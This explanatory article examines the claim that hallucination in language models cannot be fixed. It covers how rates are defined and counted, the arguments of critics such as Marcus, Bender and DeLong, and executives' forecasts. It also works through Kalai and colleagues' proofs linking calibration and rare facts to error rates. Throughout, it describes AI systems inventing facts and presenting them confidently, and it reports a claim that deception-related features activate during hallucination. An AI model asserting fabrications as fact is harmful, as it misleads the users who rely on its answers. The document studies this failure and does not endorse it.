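# The claim that hallucination in language models cannot be fixed

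## What is a hallucination, and how is it counted?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by estimating, from the words so far, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. They seldom get famous facts wrong, but on obscure ones they sometimes cite a nonexistent court case or give a birthday that is off by five months, in the same tone as the true statements around it. Researchers call this a hallucination, which is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

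Critics of language models argue that hallucination cannot be fixed, because a program that predicts text keeps no record of facts to check its sentences against. Others reply that a model can learn to decline when it has no good answer. The dispute combines three questions: whether the errors can fall to zero, whether they can become rare enough to matter little, and whether either would require a different kind of system. The answers depend heavily on what counts as a hallucination and what the count is divided by, and published figures use different definitions and denominators.

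### From a question to an invented date

Adam Tauman Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI who is well known in his field but little known outside it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday. They told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

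Those dates trace back to pretraining. Developers take a very large body of text, cut it into tokens (short words or pieces of words) and train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it, a task called next-token prediction. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability in future. This teaches the network spelling and grammar, and to follow "she was born on" with a date. It also teaches many specific dates. Einstein's birthday appears in the text many times, always as 14 March, while Kalai's may appear once or not at all.

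OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, adds that none of the statements in this text are labeled as true or false. The network is trained only on examples of fluent writing. That is enough to learn spelling, which follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, and Kalai and colleagues base a proof about rare facts on this difference.

Pretraining produces a base model, which mainly continues text. If given a question, it may add four more, as if the page were a quiz. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on sample conversations and then reward the answers that human raters or grading programs prefer. Post-training also affects how readily the assistant abstains, which means writing "I don't know" or something similar instead of guessing.

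The network converts the question about Kalai into a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. For Einstein, nearly all the probability would be on "14". For Kalai it is spread out, with perhaps 5% on "03", 4% on "15", 4% on "01" and so on through the days of the month, and some on the opening of "I don't know". (These percentages are invented for illustration.) A separate step called sampling then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities. If it picks "15", the program appends that to the text and the network computes a new list for the longer text, so a hyphen follows and then a month. The user reads "15-06". Another run samples again and may well produce a different date.

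Developers can adjust how a model picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which makes the answer repeatable but doesn't make it more accurate. A lower "temperature" shifts the odds towards the most likely tokens, and "top-p" sampling excludes the least likely ones. These settings change the wording more than the substance. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) found that a model from Llama, Meta's family of open models, gave word-for-word the same response only 34% of the time across different conditions, while the paper's classification of its answers agreed 85% of the time. Whatever the setting, "15-06" looks the same on the screen whether the "15" had a 97% chance or a 4% chance.

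### What counts and what does not

Hallucinations are plausible, unlike many other mistakes. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three wrong titles that a computer scientist might well have written, and two of the answers also named the wrong university. Misspelled words and gibberish are errors too, but they don't mislead anyone about the world, and current models rarely produce them.

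Outdated answers are harder to classify. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and a user asks in December 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model answers Tokyo, which is wrong because Paris hosted the Games that summer. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the user's input. Under that definition, the Tokyo answer is not a hallucination, and neither is a myth copied faithfully from the web. Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which would include both. The narrower definition is useful because invention and bad or stale information need different remedies, although both can mislead a user.

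Some hallucinations contradict text that the user has supplied. Researchers call these intrinsic. They use extrinsic for inventions like the birthday, which conflict with the training data or the outside world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying that the agency rejected it. Anyone can catch that error by rereading the article. The lack of a fact store, which critics point to, might explain an invented birthday, but it explains the vaccine error much less well, since the article contained the correct information.

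An intrinsic hallucination can be true. Bang and colleagues imagine a user who pastes in a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, then asks where they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" is factually correct but contradicts the document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) accounts for such cases with three choices that underlie every definition, stated or implied: what counts as the truth, which part of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In the Mars example, "Paris" is a hallucination because the document takes precedence.

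An abstention is not a hallucination, because it asserts nothing. Kim and colleagues also exclude wrong answers that express uncertainty, such as "possibly June, but I'm not sure", because the hedge gives readers a cue to check, which a confident error does not. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) draw the same line in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, but add that hedging every answer equally gives users no information. Many papers define the term more loosely. Kim and colleagues audited papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so.

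Critics of the word "hallucination" point out that in medicine it means a sensory experience without a stimulus, whereas a language model that invents a date is not perceiving anything. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for the false accounts that some patients produce to fill a gap in memory, with no intent to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) gives three reasons to prefer the term: it does not suggest that a model has senses, it is more considerate towards people with mental illness, and it implies no malice. The paper concedes that the term is still a human metaphor borrowed from psychiatry.

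Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in a narrower and more useful sense. When a model gets a question wrong, they ask it again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, none of which adds information. If the model gives a confident wrong answer every time, they call the error a confabulation, and the model probably lacks the fact or can't retrieve it. If it answers any version correctly, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the trick question, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. The test can overstate what is missing, because a wording they didn't try might have worked.

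### What to divide by

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 50.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| all questions asked | 40 of 100 = 40% | 10 of 100 = 10% |
| answers given | 40 of 100 = 40% | 10 of 50 = 20% |
| questions not answered correctly | 40 of 40 = 100% | 10 of 60 = 17% |

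All of these figures are called the "hallucination rate". Dividing by all questions gives the error rate, which measures how often a user's question gets a false answer. Dividing by answers given shows how far to trust an answer when the model gives one; Bang and colleagues report this figure. Dividing by the questions that the model failed to answer correctly shows how it behaves when it lacks the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses the name "hallucination rate" only for this last figure, and counts partly correct answers among the failures in the denominator. Model A is more accurate, by 60 to 40, but it is also more prone to fabrication, since it made something up every time it did not have the answer.

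Real models show the same pattern. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks slightly higher on accuracy, but its error rate is almost three times as high. The gap narrows to about 76% against 54% when errors are counted as a share of answers given, and widens again to 99% against 33% when they are counted as a share of questions not answered correctly.

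Every denominator in that comparison favours the same model, but the choice of denominator can also change which model looks better. Bang and colleagues put questions drawn from Wikipedia to Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B and to OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 48% of the Llama model's answers were wrong, and about 45% of GPT-4o's. But the Llama model had refused 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%. As a share of all questions asked, wrong answers therefore work out at 8% for Llama and 43% for GPT-4o. As a share of questions not answered correctly, they work out at 9% and 91%. On those two measures the Llama model is far safer, but it answered fewer than one question in ten correctly, against more than half for GPT-4o.

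A low hallucination rate can mean that a model seldom answers. Yona and colleagues note that a model that refuses every question it is less than certain about avoids hallucination but is of no practical use. An error rate should therefore be reported with the share of correct answers, because a change in how readily a model answers usually changes both. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports an example from two of its 2026 models. On closed-book factual questions, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and has a slightly lower net score.

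News coverage tends to omit what a hallucination rate is a percentage of. The Next Web (2026) reported that the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%, in a sentence that does not give the base. The Decoder put the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 50%, citing Artificial Analysis, and explained that the model answers more often when unsure. These figures do not establish that Opus 5 fabricates twelve times as often as Astra.

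### What kind of test

Two rates with the same denominator may still come from very different tests. In a closed-book test, such as AA-Omniscience or the birthday question, the model answers without search or documents. Other tests supply a source and check whether the output stays faithful to it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) cites the example of RAGTruth, a collection in which annotators marked unfaithful passages word by word. Closed-book tests mostly catch missing knowledge, while tests with a source mostly catch misreadings of the source, so a model may do well on one kind and badly on the other.

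When an answer contains several claims, the count also depends on whether the unit is the whole answer or each claim. A biography might contain 50 claims, one of them false. The simplest version of Kalai and colleagues' framework judges whole answers, so that biography is an error like any other. Counted by claim, it is 98% correct. Bang and colleagues count by claim for long answers. One program splits each sentence into separate statements, and another compares each statement with Wikipedia. They also score how many supported claims an answer contains, up to 32, because otherwise a model could do well by writing one safe sentence.

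The measured rate also depends on how hard the questions are. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tried each one on models from many laboratories to keep the set hard. A hard test separates strong models from one another, which an easy one no longer does, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often someone asking everyday questions will get a fabricated answer. Bang and colleagues sorted their Wikipedia pages into ten grades by how central each page is in the encyclopedia's network of links, a rough proxy for how often the training data cover its subject. GPT-4o's answers were wrong more often on the more obscure pages.

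Besides obscure subjects, they asked about an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* and a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, neither of which exists. Any description is therefore a fabrication, and the proper response is to abstain. On such questions, every model that gives any description has an error rate of 100% per answer given, so the only informative figure is how often a model answers instead of abstaining.

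## Who says hallucination cannot be fixed, and what do they claim?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has written the most developed version of the argument that these models hallucinate because they keep no record of facts. The best-known example in the debate is a biography of Marcus that ChatGPT wrote in 2023, which falsely said he had a pet chicken named Henrietta. He has retold the story many times. Other critics reach a similar conclusion for different reasons, and some make much stronger claims.

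### The missing database

In May 2025 Marcus added a second example in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* The actor Harry Shearer had sent Marcus an AI-written biography of himself, which Marcus attributes to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. It correctly said that Shearer voices many characters in *The Simpsons* and played the bassist in *This Is Spinal Tap*. But it also called him British, though he comes from Los Angeles, changed the bassist's name from Derek Smalls to David Stanhill, and wrongly connected Shearer with *Jaws*. Most of the correct information was on the first screen of his Wikipedia page.

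Marcus compares this to Mad Libs, a party game in which players fill in the blanks in a story. The model has learned a template in which a person is a [nationality] [profession] known for [something], and it fills each blank with words that often occur near the others. "Shearer" and "Spinal Tap" appear together so often that the model fills that blank correctly. But many actors, comedians and musicians are British, so "British" also often appears near such words, and the model sometimes puts it in the nationality blank. Marcus is less sure about Henrietta, but he suggests the model may have blended him with another Gary, Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book with "Henrietta" in the title.

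That explanation leaves out the prompt. According to Big Think, Tim Spalding had asked ChatGPT to write Marcus's biography and mention his pet. ChatGPT included a pet because the request assumed Marcus had one, so word association explains at most the pet's name. ChatGPT should still have replied that it had no information about a pet. Its mistake resembles describing a bookshop that does not exist, because in both cases the question contains a false premise and the model answers as if it were true.

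Marcus writes that the models lack the kind of "database of records" that any proper business would have. In a database, Shearer has his own row, and a program can look up, check and correct his birthplace without changing anyone else's. A few weeks later, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, Marcus made the same point in terms of a world model, which he defines as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things in some part of the world. A video game's world model tracks where each character is and what the player is carrying. He argues that nobody can point to the place in a language model that holds all its information about a given person. The network reconstructs its answer from fragments each time, and may call Shearer British one day and American the next.

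Chess is Marcus's main test case because its rules are fixed and public. When he asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly said that she can't. But in a game that a reader sent him, ChatGPT made that move. Marcus concludes that the model can recite the rule but has no board in memory to apply it to. He accepts one solid exception, a network that researchers reported in January 2023 had built an internal model of the board in the game Othello. But if training can produce a record of a game board in one network, the lack of a database in a network's design does not show that the trained network has nothing like one, and researchers have to examine its internals to find out.

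Marcus, in *Humans versus Machines*, says the cure is an AI in which facts are "first-class citizens", meaning that its designers build in a way to store facts rather than just hoping they will emerge from enough data. He says that such an AI will "probably" have a different structure. In the Shearer essay, he writes that language models can't reliably check their output against Wikipedia, and that "on their own" they may never be able to. These hedges make his position more moderate than its reputation. A language model connected to a database is no longer on its own, and Marcus says that models would not need to hallucinate if they had reliable access to the relevant databases. This condition doesn't require the facts to be stored inside the network.

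Marcus considers web search, the obvious way to give a model access to records, only a partial workaround. The Shearer biography supports him, since it came from a company whose search engine finds the right Wikipedia page in seconds. He also cites a test of 60 questions about CNN articles, on which various models hallucinated between 15% and 60% of the time even though the articles were in the prompt. Missing records can't explain those errors, so he gives a second explanation, that language models never check what they write.

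### What Marcus warned of in 2001

According to the note at the foot of the Shearer essay, Marcus has been warning about hallucinations in neural networks since 2001. Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind*, published that year, is about whether the neural networks of the time could explain human thought. In the passage closest to the present debate, Marcus reports training a small network on descriptions of 16 people, and then on a single new fact, that one of them, Aunt Esther, had won the lottery. The network learned the fact, but it also began to answer that 11 of the other 15 people had won.

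This happened because the network stored all its facts in the same set of connections. Training that linked Esther to the lottery also changed the output for anyone who shared her features. Shared connections also make such networks useful. David Rumelhart and Peter Todd had built one that learned that an emu is a bird and then inferred, without further training, that emus have feathers and wings. But when it learned that a penguin is a bird that cannot fly, it inferred that penguins have gills and scales, because the things in its training data that could not fly tended to be fish.

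Marcus argued that the mind avoids this by using separate resources for separate facts, such as Esther's win. This is recognisably the same idea as the "database of records" of 2025. Calling Shearer British also looks like the same mistake as the lottery wins, since both give a person a property that belongs to similar people. In another chapter of the book, on individuals, Marcus argued that standard networks represent a cat named Felix only as a bundle of features such as whiskers and a tail. A second cat with the same features gets the same code, so the network cannot tell the two apart.

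Marcus's claim to have seen the problem early is therefore accurate about the mechanism, although the book calls the lottery error overgeneralization and its networks did not write prose. The book is less convincing as a proof about current models, because Marcus limited his criticism to multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of layered network, and said he could not rule out designs that nobody had yet proposed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared 16 years later. It contains multilayer perceptrons but adds other components that process each word using the words around it.

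The penguin problem also had a known remedy. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly trained the network on the penguin facts mixed in with the 56 other facts it had learned, and it then got all of them right. Marcus rejected this because people don't rehearse everything they know whenever they learn something new. That is a fair objection to a theory of human memory, but it doesn't apply to engineering, where a network can be trained in whatever order works. Pretraining already mixes enormous numbers of facts, but it doesn't repeat every fact often, and a birthday that appears once in the training data benefits little from the mixing.

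### Bender, and the view that all of it is made up

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press, "This isn't fixable" (O'Brien, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*, 2023). She blames a mismatch between the technology and the uses that companies propose for it. Estimating which strings of words are likely suits a spell checker or a transcription program, which is meant to produce text that looks typical. But someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice wants true sentences, and a likely sentence may be false. On this view, the model has no defect to repair, because it is doing what it was built to do.

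Bender adds that language models only make things up, and that when their text is correct, "that is by chance". Marcus likewise says that true and false statements come from the same process of working out which words are likely, and that some errors would remain even if the training data were perfect. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a similar argument in their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*, using Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth.

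They are right that one process produces both true and false output. The same sampling step writes Einstein's birthday and Kalai's. But that process can still be reliable. A thermometer gives good and bad readings by the same mechanism, and how often it is wrong depends on how well it was made. "By chance" also understates how reliable a model is on Einstein's birthday, since nearly all the probability is on the right date. The argument shows why fluent wording is no evidence of truth, but it doesn't establish a minimum error rate.

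Bender said "This isn't fixable", but she also told O'Brien that developers may be able to tune the models to be right more often. She predicted that the remaining failures will probably concern obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them. This prediction is more useful than "This isn't fixable" because researchers can test it. GPT-4o's tendency to make more errors on more obscure Wikipedia subjects fits the prediction. If she is right, a falling error rate could also make each remaining error more dangerous, since people check less when a source is usually correct.

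Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues separately that longer answers are more likely to go wrong. If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, a 100-token answer has only about a 37% chance of being right.

The economist Brad DeLong updated the world-model argument in February 2026 in *Please*. He describes asking a chatbot for the second book in Elisabeth Wheatley's Daindreth series of fantasy novels. It listed five titles. Two were real but listed one place too late, two did not exist, and the supposed first volume, *Rise of the Sparrows*, was a real novel by a different author. The chatbot also confidently described the second book's themes, which DeLong says it invented as well. A week later he got a map of Europe in the Second World War that showed Sweden under German occupation and southern Norway still fighting as an independent ally.

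According to DeLong, a chatbot finds the conversation in its training data that most resembles the current one, copies the next token a human wrote there, and repeats the process with the longer text. He admits that this does not explain where *Rise of the Sparrows* came from, or the "Outrider" and "Champion" in the nonexistent titles. The invented titles are evidence against pure copying, since there was presumably no page to copy them from. Marcus's Mad Libs account explains them better, because a heroic noun after "Daindreth's" is the kind of blank-filling he describes. DeLong still makes the strongest claim of any of these critics, that without a world model such systems "will always hallucinate". He adds that post-training refines this tendency without removing it. Two bad answers can show that the problem still existed in 2026, but they are weak evidence that it will always exist.

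### Forecasts that it would soon be over

Some AI executives agreed with part of this. Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, told O'Brien in 2023 that models are designed to predict the next word and so will get it wrong at "some rate". Others expected the rate to become unimportant, and a few predicted when.

At a university in Delhi in June 2023, the computer scientist Ganesh Bagler asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about hallucinations. Altman replied that the problem would be in a "much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it by then. People were still talking about it when that time came, between December 2024 and June 2025. Marcus published the Shearer essay in that window, shortly after OpenAI had released o3, which hallucinated more than some of its predecessors. Later in 2025, OpenAI's own researchers published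 their paper on why models hallucinate. Altman did not say what measure of hallucination rates would show whether the problem was in a "much, much better place".

The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025", according to Crovitz in *AI gets accurate*. Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against this and said he got no reply. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also proposed a bet. Marcus then reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as allowing a model to be wrong 20% of the time, which Marcus thought unacceptable for news, biography or medical information.

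Taken in its ordinary sense, Suleyman's forecast failed. Under the 20% definition, the result depends on the test. Both o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini exceeded 20% on SimpleQA, but either could have got below it on easier questions or by abstaining more often. To settle the bet, people would first have had to agree on the questions and on how many the model had to answer.

Crovitz, who runs the news-rating company NewsGuard, made a softer forecast, that 2024 would be the year when models began to stop making things up. He reasoned that companies and governments pay for accuracy, so developers have every incentive to provide it. NewsGuard had licensed its ratings to Microsoft for this purpose. But the incentive is not evidence that the problem can be solved, which is what the critics dispute.

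Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that run these models, went further than any of them. On 6 February 2026 he told CNBC that AI had become "super useful, no longer hallucinating", in an interview that Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Capital Spending Is Appropriate, Sustainable* (2026) also covered. He had earlier said in Hong Kong that eliminating hallucinations would take several years and much more computing power, according to ITdaily's *Jensen Huang*. Models released later in 2026 still gave wrong answers on closed-book tests, so his CNBC statement is false if he meant it literally.

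The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* suggests that Huang probably meant "rarely enough that it's barely noticeable". It says the difference matters because, if hallucinations were actually solved, companies could fully automate legal advice and put AI-written code straight into use. It concedes that a model that could reliably flag how confident it is would be transformative even if it still made errors, but says models could not yet do so.

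### Guesses by a student without shame

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to the critics in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026). He recalls guessing on multiple-choice tests at school because a guess might score and a blank could not. The same logic would have justified writing "John Smith" for every historical name he didn't know, or inventing an essay on the cotton gin with a fake historian to cite. He never did either, because the tiny chance of a mark wasn't worth looking like an idiot. A language model isn't held back by embarrassment. It makes trillions of guesses during training, and Alexander argues that it keeps guessing in conversation.

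He accepts that a model straight out of pretraining makes things up all the time, which is close to what Bender says. He is more interested in why finished assistants often don't, and his explanation is that post-training lowers the rate until the company considers it acceptable. He disputes the inference that a model that hallucinates must be a "stochastic parrot", a phrase that Bender and her co-authors coined in 2021 for a system that strings words together without meaning. If students bluff in exams for ordinary reasons, bluffing can't prove that a model is blindly matching patterns.

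The exam analogy is imperfect because next-token prediction penalizes a network for putting too much probability on the wrong tokens, so training does not simply reward bold guesses. The analogy also can't settle the factual disagreement between Alexander and Marcus over whether models can distinguish truth from falsehood. Alexander thinks that the model produces "John Smith" while registering that the answer is unlikely to be right, and he says that researchers have seen features related to deception become active inside models as they hallucinate. Marcus thinks that models can't distinguish truth from falsehood at all. If Alexander is right, developers could train the model to act on a signal it already contains. If Marcus is right, the model could learn to say "I don't know" but would have no good way of choosing when to say it.

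### Five claims

"Hallucination cannot be fixed" can mean at least five things, and evidence that disposes of one may leave the others untouched.

1. Errors cannot reach zero. Amodei's "some rate" implies this, and so does Marcus's remark about perfect data. Since constant abstention would trivially achieve zero, the claim is only interesting for systems that answer a reasonable share of questions. One such system with a guarantee against false statements would refute it. A clean test result would not, since the next question might be the one it gets wrong.

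2. The prediction objective forces fabrication. This is DeLong's position and The Decoder's, and the OpenAI paper of 2025 defends a version of it for base models. A base model that predicted text as well as its rivals and still rarely made up facts would refute it at that stage. An assistant is a different case, because post-training has changed the network. There, it would be enough to show a model that still writes one token at a time but abstains on most of the facts it lacks.

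3. A network cannot tell what it knows. Marcus says this most directly. Researchers could refute it by finding a signal inside the network that predicts whether an answer will be right, provided that it also works on new kinds of question and does more than track how famous the subject is. Reliable statements of confidence from the model itself would count too.

4. Rates cannot fall to useful levels. Bender's "mismatch" comes closest to this, and her wording ties it to particular uses. The head of Jasper AI, which sells marketing text, told O'Brien that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because they gave his customers ideas. For Bagler's recipes one invented ingredient could spoil the dish. A refutation therefore has to name a use and a tolerable error rate, and then show a model that stays below that rate on the questions people really ask, while still answering most of them.

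5. A different architecture is required. DeLong asserts this and Marcus thinks it probable. An ordinary language model that met the standard for a demanding use would refute it. A language model that met the standard only with a search engine or database attached would be harder to score, because Marcus could call that a different kind of system and its developers could call it the same model with a tool. Marcus already counts Stockfish, the leading chess program, as a hybrid, since it evaluates positions with a neural network but keeps track of the board and generates legal moves with conventional code.

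## Does learning to predict text force a model to make things up?

DeLong holds that a system trained to continue text will always make things up. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a narrower claim. One of its examples is a post reporting that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well because people often write such posts. If the same program wrote its own posts, nearly all would be false, since it has no information about who ate what. Predicting well means giving some probability to sentences like the one about Wilkins, so a model that samples from its predictions will sometimes write one.

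Kalai and Vempala show that a model that predicts text well has to produce falsehoods even if every document it was trained on is true. The rate depends on how many facts are rare. They also assume that each document contains at most one fact, the world never changes and no user asks a misleading question. They add that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, because post-training can change the model.

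The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to questions, abstentions and many other kinds of error. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 under a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

### Writing is harder than judging

The extended proof compares writing texts with judging whether they are valid. It starts with a finite set of plausible texts and divides them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model writes a text from E. The training data again contains only valid texts, and "I don't know" counts as valid.

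In what Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem, a judge sees one statement at a time and labels it valid or invalid. Half the statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random from E. err_iiv is the share of statements that the judge labels wrongly.

Any language model can take this quiz without further training, because it already gives every text a probability. A probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, counts as a vote for "valid", and anything lower counts as "invalid". Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that judges badly in this way must also write badly:

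err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration.

To see where the terms come from, suppose people write about 1,000 birthdays, all equally often, and a model has learned 800 of them. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so the threshold is 1 in 364,000. For each of the other 200 people, the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date gets 1 in 365,000, just under the threshold, so the model as judge rejects them all, including the 200 true ones, which are a fifth of all true statements. Since true statements make up half the quiz, err_iiv is 10%. By the bound, the error rate is at least 20% minus about 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because a fifth of what it writes is about those 200 people, and it gets their date right only once in 365 tries.

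The general proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the judge's mistakes are false statements that it accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much. Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are true statements that it rejects. If these make up a fifth of real text, a calibrated model also gives about a fifth of its probability to statements below the threshold. Nearly all of that goes to false statements, because there are only |V| true ones and each gets at most 1/|E|.

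### Why training favours calibrated guessing

δ is the gap between the percentage of its probability that the model assigns to statements above the threshold and the percentage of real text that those statements make up. In the birthday case both are 80%, so δ is zero.

The model could avoid every error by writing "I don't know" a fifth of the time instead of guessing. All of its probability would then be above the threshold, compared with 80% for real text, so δ would be 20%. The right-hand side of the bound would fall below zero, so the theorem would allow an error rate of zero.

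Pretraining works against this solution. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p(x) over real text, where p(x) is the probability the model gives text x. If the model gives zero probability to a sentence in that text, the loss is infinite. In the example, a fifth of new text is about people whose birthdays the model has not learned. To predict that text, the model has to assign a fifth of its probability to statements about those birthdays. It cannot distinguish the right dates from the wrong ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

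Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't change the conclusion, according to the 2026 version of the proof. The model learns how often people write the phrase, but people write it when they lack a fact themselves, which has little to do with the gaps in the model's training.

Kalai and colleagues also give a general reason to expect a small δ. They multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a number s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. At s = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the slope of the loss with respect to s is equal in size to δ. If δ is not zero, moving s slightly in one direction reduces the loss, so an easy improvement is still available to the training algorithm. This argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training continues until small changes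 stop helping.

A small δ is a weak requirement, since a program that gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero and be useless. In tests of a real model, OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that uses rewards, made its calibration worse. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's graphs but caution that calibration on a multiple-choice test is not the calibration over free text that their theorem uses.

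### Turing's estimate of the unseen

To calculate the bound for facts like birthdays, we have to estimate how often a model will be asked to produce text about facts that were not in its training data. Kalai and Vempala use a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once. The method estimates a 20% chance that her next butterfly will belong to a new species. To see why, suppose she sets aside each butterfly in turn and checks whether the other 99 include its species. For those 20 they do not, so each of the 20 would have been a new species if she had caught it last.

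The singleton rate, sr, applies the same count to training data. It is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. Kalai and Vempala called such facts "monofacts" in their earlier paper. If a collection of text gives Einstein's birthday 80 times and the birthdays of 20 other people once each, then 20 of the 21 birthdays are singletons, but the singleton rate is 20% because the 20 singletons are divided by 100 examples. The error rate in the theorem also gives common questions more weight, so people who ask mainly about obscure subjects can expect more errors than it suggests.

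Singletons matter because their number can be used to estimate how many other facts are missing from the training data, and a calibrated model has to guess those missing facts. The theorem does not imply that the model gets the singletons themselves wrong. A network may memorize a birthday from one mention.

For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

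where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N is the number of training examples. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. With 100 million examples, the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.015. If the singleton rate is 0.20, then

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. This guarantee weakens with fewer examples, dropping to about 8% with one million and disappearing with 10,000. The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement of a real training corpus.

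Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly as strong as it can be. An efficient algorithm can be perfectly calibrated and, with these numbers, get at most about 20% wrong. Calibration alone therefore cannot force an error rate much above the singleton rate.

More training data would not necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers deliberately remove duplicate documents, so more facts appear only once. In many large collections, the share of items that appear once also stays about the same as the collection grows. For example, minutes of public meetings contain many details that nobody repeats elsewhere.

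### Facts with no pattern

This calculation applies only to what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. Each question about such a fact has one correct answer, which was no more likely to be correct than any of the alternatives, and knowing one answer doesn't help with another. There is also only one way to write each answer. Birthdays nearly fit this description. Arithmetic doesn't fit because a network can learn the rule, and nationality doesn't because a person's name or career gives clues. The calculation also doesn't cover false training data or types of question that are rare in training.

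The bound gives no minimum error rate for country capitals either, but for another reason. Training data mention capitals so often that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models do rarely get them wrong. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, even though the same reasoning suggests that models should do well on books and articles. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a title usually appears on several web pages.

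Kalai and Vempala concluded that the rarity of facts does not explain these errors. In their revised paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may represent the titles poorly, and concede that it is less reliable here than a database filled from the same training data. This concession helps Marcus's case. The singleton theorem does not explain why a model gets well-documented facts wrong, as in his Shearer example, but the missing database he points to might.

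Poor representation can also force a model to make errors. Older trigram models predicted each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong half the time. Modern models use the whole sentence and avoid this error.

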